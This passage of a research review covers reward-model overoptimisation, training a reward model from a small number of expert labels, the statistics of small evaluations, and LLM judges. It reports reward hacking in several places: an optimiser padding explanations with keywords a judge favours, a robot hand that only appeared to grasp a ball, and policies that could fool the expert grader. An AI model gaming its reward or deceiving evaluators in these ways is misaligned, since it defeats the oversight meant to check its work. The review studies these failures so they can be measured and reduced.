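where α and β depend on the reward model. α describes how fast the policy improves at first, and β how fast the errors take over. For best-of-n the gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a gain of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4 the whole gain has gone. A more robust reward model with half the β would double the peak and put it twice as far away.

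The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is a good test for a formula found by trial and error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO. DITTO uses DPO, so it is probably prone to overoptimisation too.

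The experiment's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" illustrate the process. Of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Of 100 answers, the proxy scored a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Of 30,000 answers, the proxy scored a sentence about potholes highest. The gold model scored that sentence 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the stand-in for human judgement also made mistakes.

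Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the gold score falls behind. One is plain noise. If a proxy's score is the true score plus independent random error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero, then

expected true score = proxy score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

When the two variances are equal, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true score of only 1.5. A higher proxy score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise can't make the policy worse. The policy gets worse only if the proxy follows a rule that holds among the labelled answers but fails outside them. For example, if the longer answers among the physician's 100 were always better, the reward model may learn to reward length, and training will then produce answers far longer than any she saw.

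The team also varied the amount of data. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though α and β did not follow a simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same 2,000 lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

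The 2,000-comparison threshold is probably due more to the models tested than to a general need for that many labels, so it may not rule out training on 100 comparisons. The proxies were GPT-3 models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and each had to learn the whole task of judging from the comparisons. Newer models can often judge fairly well without any labels.

The KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and it did not raise the best gold score the policy could reach, though the team warns that this may depend on their settings. Collecting fresh labels looks more promising. If developers split training into k equal stages and build a new reward model from new labels before each one, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × ln k, so each doubling of k adds the same amount. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, and it assumes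 that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances sum to d.

### How far can 100 labels take a policy?

Gao and colleagues left open how the attainable gain depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, M the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that developers allow, and p the chance that an answer from the labelled set would be a candidate answer to a new prompt. In their model the gain can't exceed

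σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so moving the policy further than K = ln(1 + 2pM) brings no further gain. The table gives this value of K, the corresponding number of answers in best-of-n sampling, and the limit on the gain.

| Comparisons (M) | Relevance (p) | Useful K | Best-of-n equivalent | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.3 | about 545 | 3.3σ |
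| 100 | 0.01 | 1.1 | about 7 | 1.5σ |
| 10,000 | 1 | 9.9 | about 54,000 | 4.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 5.3 | about 545 | 3.3σ |

Increasing the number of labels a hundredfold raises the limit by only about a third when every label is relevant. If there are few labels and their relevance is doubtful, the policy should hardly move.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and much smaller proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score from best-of-n sampling rose roughly in line with √(ln M), though ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The √(ln M) relationship also held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. In these experiments, they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy, and no people supplied preferences.

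The model's main assumption is that the quality of each answer is an independent random draw, so a label on one answer gives no information about any other. This matters a great deal for small label sets. A pretrained model can learn something about other answers from each label, so the σ limits are a guide to how quickly returns diminish, not a ceiling on what 100 good labels can do.

Another way to get more from old labels is to reweight them. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model fits the answers of the policy that existed when people labelled them. Even unlimited labels on those answers may leave it wrong about later ones, because a model that can't match human judgement everywhere will match it best where the labels are. Their method retrains the reward model from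 time to time and multiplies each comparison's loss by

[π(preferred) / π₁(preferred)] × [π(rejected) / π₁(rejected)]

where π is the current policy and π₁ the one that wrote the labelled answers. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each of two answers, their comparison counts 9 times. If it is a third as likely, the comparison counts one ninth. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this did better than standard RLHF without any new labels. But among only 100 comparisons, a handful could end up with nearly all the weight, and no weighting can supply a judgement on a kind of answer that the physician never saw.

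### Stopping to ask the expert again

Ye and Benton tested the remaining option, which is to go back to the expert during training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the policy against a reward model.
2. Stop when the expert's own scores for the policy's outputs start to fall.
3. Collect the expert's written feedback on fresh outputs.
4. Update the reward model with this feedback and continue training.

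The reward model and the policy were copies of the same language model. The reward model read a grading prompt and an output, wrote out its reasoning and gave a score. A stronger language model served as the expert.

In the first of two settings, Qwen3-8B wrote the short stories mentioned earlier. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment for each. A plan had to be about 1,000 words long, specific enough to carry out without further decisions, and feasible in about a week. There were about 300 proposals for training and 60 for testing. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert, with instructions to give 50 points to a plan that a median alignment researcher might write and 100 to one by a world-class researcher.

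To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They report every other method by the share of this improvement that it achieved:

performance gap recovered = (score with the method − starting score) / (score with direct training − starting score)

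A method that raised the stories' average by 13 points would have recovered a third of the gap. The top of the scale is somewhat arbitrary, because direct training eventually made the outputs repetitive and the researchers chose the cutoff by hand.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with the expert's grading prompt, never updated | 8% | 39% |
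| Improving the policy's prompt, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Reward model with rubrics in its prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned reward model, smaller label sets | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned reward model, largest label set | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The "times fewer" figures compare each method with direct training. The first row is the baseline for the updates. It also used some expert scores, because the researchers checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the version from before the decline.

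### Updating the prompt

The least resource-intensive update changes only the reward model's prompt. To write rubrics, the expert model received 10 outputs, along with its own critiques and the reward model's, and wrote grading instructions meant to make the two models agree. The researchers generated 20 candidate prompts for stories and 10 for plans, measured how well each agreed with the expert, and averaged the scores from the best three.

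Most of the expert's work went into checking. A rubric needed only 10 graded outputs, but choosing between the candidates took 800 graded stories or 960 graded plans, and each test for over-optimisation took another 100. The physician's 100 grades would be enough for one of those tests and nothing else. The researchers thought frequent tests were necessary because over-optimisation began at very different points in different runs, and a policy was hard to repair once it had over-optimised.

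For stories, rubrics clearly improved on the 8% baseline, but nearly all of the gain came by the first update, and three more rounds of rewriting added little. For plans, rubrics recovered about 35% against a baseline of 39%. The difference is less than one point on the expert's scale, so the rubrics neither helped nor did noticeable harm. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit grading guidance. Haiku and its expert also come from the same company and may share some preferences, which would make the baseline unusually strong.

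Giving the reward model five complete examples of the expert's grading worked worse than giving it rubrics in both settings. With some of these few-shot prompts, the reward model's grades matched the expert's well at the start, but the policy over-optimised against them sooner. A likely reason is that a rubric states a criterion in general terms, while an example shows it applied to one story, so the reward model has to infer how the criterion applies to other kinds of story.

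One variation fits this explanation. Each story prompt had its own two graded examples, so the examples were always about the same topic as the story to be graded. With this setup, which used about 5,000 expert samples, the policy recovered around 35% of the gap. The same approach brought no improvement for research plans.

A small set of labels can also make a prompt look better than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grading prompt tuned on 15 software directories. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time on those directories, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. In the same work, an automatic optimiser wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of keywords that a judge weighted heavily. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no improvement in the reasoning.

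Ye and Benton also tried two ways of picking more informative outputs for the expert to comment on. One picked the outputs on which the reward model's repeated grades varied most, and the other picked those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither did better than picking at random. Two prompts written from the same outputs differed more from each other than the selection methods did on average.

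That result covers prompts that can hold only 5 to 10 graded outputs, chosen from a pool of about 100, so it doesn't show that choosing which outputs to grade is useless in general. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that a method which chooses informative comparisons as it trains matched the results of 200,000 ordinary labels with fewer than 20,000. Their method combines several changes, and even that smaller number is far more than one expert could supply. Active learning, in which the system chooses what the expert labels, may need more labels before it helps.

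### Updating the weights

Fine-tuning the reward model on the expert's written critiques worked much better. For stories, the largest version, which started with 20,000 graded outputs and added 10,000 at each update, recovered the whole gap. The smallest, which started with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update, recovered about 80% of it. For plans, the smaller amounts were enough to recover the whole gap.

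Fresh labels were necessary. The researchers trained new policies from scratch, each against a reward model from a successive round of the story experiment. The reward models all agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained policy's stories. Training against the one trained only on those stories did not recover the full gap, but training against the second- and third-round models did.

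With Qwen, fine-tuning the reward model on a small number of critiques at first made it agree less with the expert than it had with a prompt alone. Agreement recovered and then improved only with more data and repeated passes. The researchers recommend a first batch of 1,000 to 10,000 or more graded outputs, so fine-tuning on the physician's 100 critiques might well make the reward model worse.

### Why scores alone failed sooner

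Ye and Benton also trained a reward model on the expert's scores without the critiques, using as many graded stories as their largest version. Each update brought the reward model back into agreement with the expert on current stories, but within 200 steps the policy over-optimised against it and the agreement collapsed. A reward model trained on full critiques was far more robust, despite starting with about a seventh as many stories.

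One plausible explanation is that a critique contains more information than a number. If a story scores 62, the reward model has to infer whether the plot, the clichés or the length lowered the score, and it may attribute the score to length. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* criticises reinforcement learning in general for compressing an evaluator's explanation into a single number.

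The other explanation is that the two reward models grade differently. The model trained on critiques writes a critique before it scores a story, while the model trained on scores gives a score immediately. Writing a critique first may help a model find faults it would otherwise miss, even if both models had learned from equally informative labels.

*RLBFF* (Wang et al., 2026) turns written feedback into yes-or-no principles, such as whether the information is accurate, and trains a reward model to decide whether an answer satisfies them. Wang et al. report that these reward models can beat Bradley–Terry models trained on the same amount of data. This suggests that richer labels help, but the comparison used fixed test sets, which don't show how accurate a reward model stays when a policy trains against it.

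*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges that reason and judges that don't. With judges that don't reason, the familiar pattern appeared, in which the policy's scores from the training judge rose while its scores from a gold-standard judge fell. Policies trained against reasoning judges reached very high scores from both. However, the gold-standard judge was also a model, so a policy could have learned to score well with both judges without writing responses that a person would rate highly.

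In another experiment, Ye and Benton showed the reward model the expert's critiques, had it write its own versions, and fine-tuned it on those. This worked about as well as training it to imitate the expert's critiques on the same number of stories, and leaving out the expert's scores made no difference. If that holds for human experts, the physician could explain what is wrong with an answer without deciding whether it deserves a 4 or a 5.

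### Can agreement predict success?

Developers could save a lot of labels if they could tell in advance whether a reward model was good enough. Ye and Benton used a measure called advantage correlation. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score of other outputs for the same prompt. Their reinforcement learning depends on these differences.

Suppose the physician and the reward model both score four answers to one question.

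| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's score | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Her advantage | −15 | −5 | 5 | 15 |
| Reward model's score | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Its advantage | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

We multiply the two advantages in each column and add the products, which gives 22.5 + 2.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 40. We then divide this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(500 × 5) = 50, to get a correlation of 0.8. The advantage correlation is the average of this correlation over many prompts.

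The reason to expect it to work is a simple approximation. If one small training step changes each answer's probability in proportion to the reward model's advantage, then the expected change in the expert's score is proportional to the average of

(expert's score) × (reward model's advantage)

A positive correlation should therefore mean that training helps. In practice, the correlation was useful for choosing between reward models of the same type, since rubrics with a higher initial correlation usually led to better policies. It was less useful for deciding whether to continue training. In later rounds of the story experiment, the correlation was sometimes positive while the expert's scores fell. Even a more exact version of the estimate, calculated from the training gradients, kept predicting improvement while scores were falling.

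To see how this can happen in the example, suppose training leads the policy to a fifth kind of answer, which the reward model scores at 10 and the physician at 20. Adding this answer lowers the correlation from 0.8 to about −0.55. The measure is based on the outputs the policy writes now, so it can miss over-optimisation, which comes from outputs the policy hardly writes yet. Ye and Benton suggest that sudden failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, may explain why their estimates were too optimistic. A clear reading also took on the order of 1,000 graded outputs.

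### From a model expert to a human one

No one appears to have published a replication of this experiment with human experts. The closest work using human feedback is older and addresses an easier question. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* used a small amount of human-written feedback to train models to summarise texts and write programs. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 records of written feedback. Both suggest that people's comments can be an efficient training signal, but neither tests how long a reward model built from such comments stays reliable when another model is trained hard against it.

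A human expert would differ from Claude in ways that could matter. Claude followed one fixed prompt, did not tire, and could write a long critique of every output, although its scores for the same story varied by 4 to 5 points between attempts. A physician might write only two lines per output, and her view of what makes a good answer might change after she had read a few hundred.

Experts can also be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. Ye and Benton measured success by the expert's score, so an output that deceived the expert would have counted as an improvement.

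The experiment was also small, with two tasks and one or two runs of each method. Differences between runs can't explain the gap between 8% and 80%, but they could explain smaller gaps, such as the one between 35% and 39%.

Most importantly, ten times fewer labels than direct training still meant around 10,000 critiques. At ten minutes each, they would take the physician about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year. The comparison also makes any method look better than it should, because nobody would try to collect the 100,000 scores used in direct training from human experts.

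With only 100 grades, it is probably wiser not to train hard against a reward model. The physician could write a rubric from 10 of the grades and use it to pick the best of a few answers to each question, which changes the policy very little. She could then use the other 90 to check whether the chosen answers are better than ones picked at random.

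## How can one tell whether a few labels have generalised?

The physician's remaining 90 grades cover 45 pairs of answers, each with one that the rubric chose and one picked at random. Suppose she gives the chosen answer the higher grade in 27 pairs, or 60%. The true share could then plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected if the rubric made no difference. She therefore can't tell whether the rubric worked, even though she used nine times as many labels for the test as for the rubric.

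Published experiments can also use many more examples for evaluation than for development. Med-PaLM's evaluation used more than three times as many questions as its training, and Ye and Benton needed far more graded outputs to choose between rubrics than to write them. Pretraining lets a model learn from a few labels, but it doesn't reduce the number of cases needed for a precise test, since a test's precision depends mostly on that number.

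### How precise is a small test?

Suppose a model's verdicts match the physician's on a share p of n randomly drawn cases. The usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If she repeated the test many times with new cases, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate of agreement. With measured agreement of 80%, the formula gives these intervals:

| Test labels | 95% interval | Physician's time at ten minutes each |
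|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | 8 hours |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 17 hours |
| 250 | ±5.0 points | 42 hours |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 167 hours |

Halving the interval takes four times as many labels.

For small tests, even these intervals are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has zero width, as if the model's true accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson score interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 40 matches out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89%.

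The cases also have to be independent. A model that misinterprets a question will probably get most of its answers to that question wrong. In the extreme case, where its answers to each question are all right or all wrong, the physician learns no more from grading ten answers to each of ten questions than from grading one answer to each. She'd do better to grade one answer to each of 100 questions.

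An evaluator comparing two models can save labels by giving both the same questions. Suppose the old model gets 70 of 100 right and the new one gets 80. If each answered a different set of 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would be 10 ± 12 points, which includes zero. Now suppose both answered the same 100, and the new model got 14 right that the old one got wrong and 4 wrong that the old one got right. The interval becomes 10 ± 8 points, so the improvement is probably real.

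### Rare failures

If the physician finds no dangerous answers among 100, how common could they still be? With a true failure rate of q, the chance of seeing none in n random cases is (1 − q)^n. As in the proof of the Occam bound, the highest rate that she can't exclude with 95% confidence is then

q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean test of 100 answers is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

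Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the model's answers is dangerous and that it answers 5,000 questions a week. It would give about five dangerous answers a week, but a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 90% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the physician would have to grade 3,000 answers without finding a dangerous one, which would take her 500 hours. If she found one, she would have to grade about 4,700 in total to support the same claim. These figures assume that she recognises every dangerous answer. If she notices only half of them, finding none in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true rate as high as 6%.

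Average scores don't help either, because a failure in one answer out of 1,000 barely changes the average. The physician could instead look for failures by asking, for example, about infants or about symptoms that patients tend to play down. This is a much better way to find dangerous answers, but it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

### Which cases to test

To estimate that, she needs a random sample of the questions patients actually ask, with the finished model's answers. Labels collected through active learning aren't suitable, since the system chose those cases to be informative, often because the model was unsure about them.

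Suppose the model is unsure about 200 of 1,000 answers and wrong on 30% of those, and is wrong on 5% of the other 800. Its overall error rate is 10%. A test on the unsure cases alone would give 30%, and a test with 50 cases from each group would give 17.5%. *Active Testing* (2021) describes how to correct this bias by giving less weight to cases that were more likely to be selected. In the test with 50 cases from each group, the unsure group should count for 20% of the estimate and the other group for 80%, which brings the estimate back to 10%. With a good selection rule, the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from a random sample of the same size. But every case must have some chance of selection. If the physician never looks at answers the model was sure about, weighting can't account for the mistakes among them.

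*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) distinguishes the bias that comes from picking cases the model is unsure about from the bias that comes from testing a model on its own training data. The first usually makes a model look worse than it is, while the second makes it look better, because the model may have memorised those cases.

Developers can also overfit to a test set without training on it. The rule of three is the Occam bound for a rule fixed before seeing any labels, which has a prior weight of 1. Suppose developers try 20 grading prompts on the same 100 test cases and keep one that made no mistakes. Each prompt has a prior weight of 1/20, so the bound on its error rate doubles from 3% to 6%. It's safer to choose the prompt on one set of labels and measure its accuracy on another, though this takes more of the expert's time.

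### When experts disagree

A model can't match the physician's labels perfectly if the labels contain mistakes. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) covers the simplest case, in which experts give yes-or-no verdicts and make mistakes independently of each other. Two experts then disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If each is wrong on a share ε of cases,

rate of disagreement = 2ε(1 − ε)

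Suppose two physicians disagree about whether an answer is safe in 18% of cases. Solving the equation gives ε = 10%, so a model that always knew the right verdict would agree with either physician only 90% of the time. If a model agrees with one of them 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers, its true accuracy is

(0.80 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 87.5%

The uncertainty grows as well. With 50 test labels, the interval of ±11 points for agreement becomes about ±14 points for accuracy.

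The assumption that the physicians' errors are independent is a strong one. If both physicians overlook the same rare disease, they will agree and both be wrong, so their rate of disagreement will understate their mistakes.

Something other than label errors can hold a model back. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the phone has finished, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct. The best model scored 86.13%, well below that ceiling. A score far above the ceiling would mean the model had learned the labellers' mistakes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats any such score as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked into training, or that the model and the ceiling were measured differently. It also calculates the ceiling and scores the model using separate groups of labellers,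 so that the same random errors don't affect both.

All of this treats disagreement as error, but *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes error from disagreement that reflects people's different beliefs and experiences. Suppose 70% of physicians prefer a short answer to every question and 30% prefer a long one. Two random physicians would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A model that always preferred the short answer would agree with a random physician 70% of the time, without having better judgement than they do. If the developers want the model to follow one particular physician, the ceiling on its agreement with her depends on how consistently she would grade the same answers on another day.

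### Does a reward model's accuracy predict a good policy?

Developers would like to test a reward model on held-out comparisons without having to train a policy against it. Whether that works depends on how they intend to use the reward model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and measured how well policies optimised against the others scored by that standard. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a test of 1,865 prompts in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They compared 113 reward models' scores on this test with how well each model chose among 16 answers to questions from other benchmarks. *PRMB* (2026) did something similar for counselling conversations.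 Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models against each of 13 reward models. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy predicts the results perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't predict them at all.

| Study | Use of the reward model | Correlation of accuracy with results |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Picking the best of 16 answers | 0.87 |
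| Wen and colleagues | Picking the best of n answers | 0.75 |
| *PRMB* | Picking the best of n counselling replies | 0.70 with its own test, 0.63 with RewardBench 2 |
| Wen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 0.64 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

A reward model's accuracy predicts well how it will do at picking among a few answers, but poorly how it will do in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further from the answers in the test. The 0.64 may also be too high, because those reward models differed only in how much random noise their training labels contained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of 2024, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results of RLHF.

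Malik and colleagues also trained policies against 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring ones produced weak policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of about the same quality. A high-scoring reward model could still give poor results if it came from a different family of models than the policy, or if its training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. So a low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score isn't enough to trust one.

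Part of the explanation is that some of a reward model's mistakes do no harm. In the simplified setting that Shang and colleagues analyse, training increases an answer's score inside the model at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer, with a reward of 1, 1% of the time and a decent answer, with a reward of 0.8, 30% of the time, and that all its other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the excellent answer's score initially rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the decent answer's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37. The policy settles on the decent answer and may take a very long time to leave it. A reward model that wrongly gave the decent answer −1 would lead the policy to the excellent one sooner, though an accuracy test would count this as a mistake.

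A reward model can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. For example, it might prefer a kind reply to an upset user because the reply contains a bulleted list. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks, but a policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B collapsed. On one benchmark, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts rested on unsound reasons, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's. Two reward models are too few to establish a general rule, and another language model judged the reasons. Still, the result suggests asking the physician why she prefers an answer and checking whether the reward model gives the same reason.

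Tests on the current policy's own answers seem to work better early in training, but they can become unreliable later. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such answers to predict which changes to a reward model would most widen the gap between its scores and those of stronger judges. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.94 over the first 30 training steps. By step 200, the ranking of the changes designed for the experiment had reversed, although the ranking of three real upgrades held. Ye and Benton's advantage correlation was similarly unreliable later in training. The physician therefore has to grade the trained policy's answers as well.

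### A language model as the judge

A language model can grade thousands of answers in the expert's place. If it approves 80% of 10,000 answers, the 95% interval is ±0.8 percentage points. But this interval is for the model's approval rate, which may differ from the expert's, and grading more answers won't remove that bias.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests judges for nine biases, including favouring an answer for its position, length or agreement with majority opinion. It cites an earlier test that found signs of bias in about 40% of comparisons. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong, a particular problem for medical advice. Judges that also handle images have similar faults, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that they tend to give their own outputs higher scores.

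The biases differ between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. A fixed correction for length would therefore make some judges worse.

A biased judge can still rank systems correctly. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that all the models it tested as judges of spoken answers favoured longer ones, but GPT-4o-Audio still ranked the systems almost as people did, with a correlation above 0.9. The bias mostly affected close comparisons and didn't favour any particular system. The ranking may be less reliable when one of the systems is a policy trained against a reward model that favours long answers. Its answers will be longer than the original model's, and a judge with the same bias will score the extra length as an improvement.

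Developers can reduce some of these problems by randomising the order of the answers and using a judge from a different model family. They can also use a few expert labels to correct the judge's results. Suppose the judge approves 88% of 10,000 answers, and the physician checks a random 100 of its verdicts. She rejects 9 answers that it approved and approves 1 that it rejected, so the judge's approval rate is 8 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 80%. The interval is about ±6 points, compared with ±7.8 from her 100 labels alone. She would need about 170 labels to get the same precision without the judge. The correction is much less useful for rare failures. If the judge approves one dangerous answer in 1,000 because the answer sounds confident, the physician's 100 cases will probably not include one.

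## What should experts be asked for, and how?

A developer who has a few days of a physician's time must decide, before any labelling starts, which cases to show her, whether to ask her to write, compare, score or explain, and what to do if a colleague disagrees with her. If the developer gets these decisions wrong, the physician may have to grade everything again.

### Whom to ask

Projects differ a lot in whom they treat as an expert. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for which contractors from Scale AI judged answers to general questions, searching the internet when unsure of a fact. For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers labelled answers themselves against a policy on how a chatbot should handle unsafe requests. HealthBench, a test set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI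 released in 2025, drew on 262 physicians. A physician is the right person to judge whether a dose is safe, but a patient may be a better judge of whether the explanation is clear.

Which physician the developer asks may matter less. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Differences in the physicians' general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. A single physician is therefore unlikely to be much stricter or more lenient than others overall, but her verdict on any one answer may well differ from a colleague's.

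Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less on cases in their own specialty. This was a weak test, because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases she had graded.

No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how often a physician would contradict herself. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases. A developer could mix ten answers a physician has already graded into her later work. If she gave the same verdict on eight, her true consistency could be from about 49% to 94%, so this check would detect only serious inconsistency.

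### Which cases to show

Other HealthBench physicians had sorted many of the questions by whether they involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind. When a question left out information or was ambiguous, graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases. When the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians easily agree that a good answer should admit when the medicine is uncertain.

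The developer could therefore reduce disagreement by adding the patient's age and how long the ear has hurt. But real patients leave such details out, and a good answer may need to ask for them. Physicians disagreed most on criteria about seeking context, in 30.0% of cases. It's probably better to keep some incomplete questions and agree with the physician beforehand on what a good answer should do. Most disagreement would remain, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of it.

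The answers shown to the expert matter as much as the questions. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. A sample of only obvious cases would therefore give consistent labels but teach the model little.

A random sample may also contain no example of an important fault. Mu and colleagues solved this by having a model write answers to specification. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, they might generate one ideal refusal, two with randomly chosen faults such as scolding the user, and one answer that gave the forbidden content. The physician's developer could likewise have a model write an answer that reassures a patient with facial weakness and no pain.

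### What form the answer should take

| Form | What the learner finds out | Cost to the expert | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | One answer she would accept, but not which parts matter | Writing a whole answer | Anything she left out may look unwanted |
| Comparison | Which of two answers is better, and by how much if she is asked | Reading two answers | Both may be bad, and their order can affect the verdict |
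| Score | Roughly how good one answer is | Reading one answer | Different answers get the same score |
| Written feedback | What is wrong and why | Reading, then writing a paragraph | The text may not mention what decided her verdict |
| Rubric | Which qualities count and how much | Writing about ten criteria per question | Faults that no criterion mentions cost nothing |

To compare these forms fairly, the same people must judge the same answers in each way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* did this for three of the forms. Three to five contractors first rated each of two answers on five scales, including helpfulness. They then chose the better one, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. The team trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench.

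| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model as judge) | 84.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Written reasons followed by a verdict | 88.1 |
| The same format with the verdict alone | 90.0 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well once the comparisons included how strong each preference was. The weighting multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to that strength, so a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. Subtracting the strength inside the formula, as the Llama 2 team had done, brought no overall improvement. The physician may as well use whichever form she finds easier, provided she also says how strong her preference is.

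Ratings and comparisons also complement each other a little. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the contractors still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so comparisons picked up differences that the ratings missed. But the contractors preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, which may mean that the order influenced them or that stronger models wrote more of the second answers. Randomising the order would prevent the problem. Asking for ratings on more scales was not useful, since a reward model trained on all five scales scored 92.4, slightly below the one trained on helpfulness alone.

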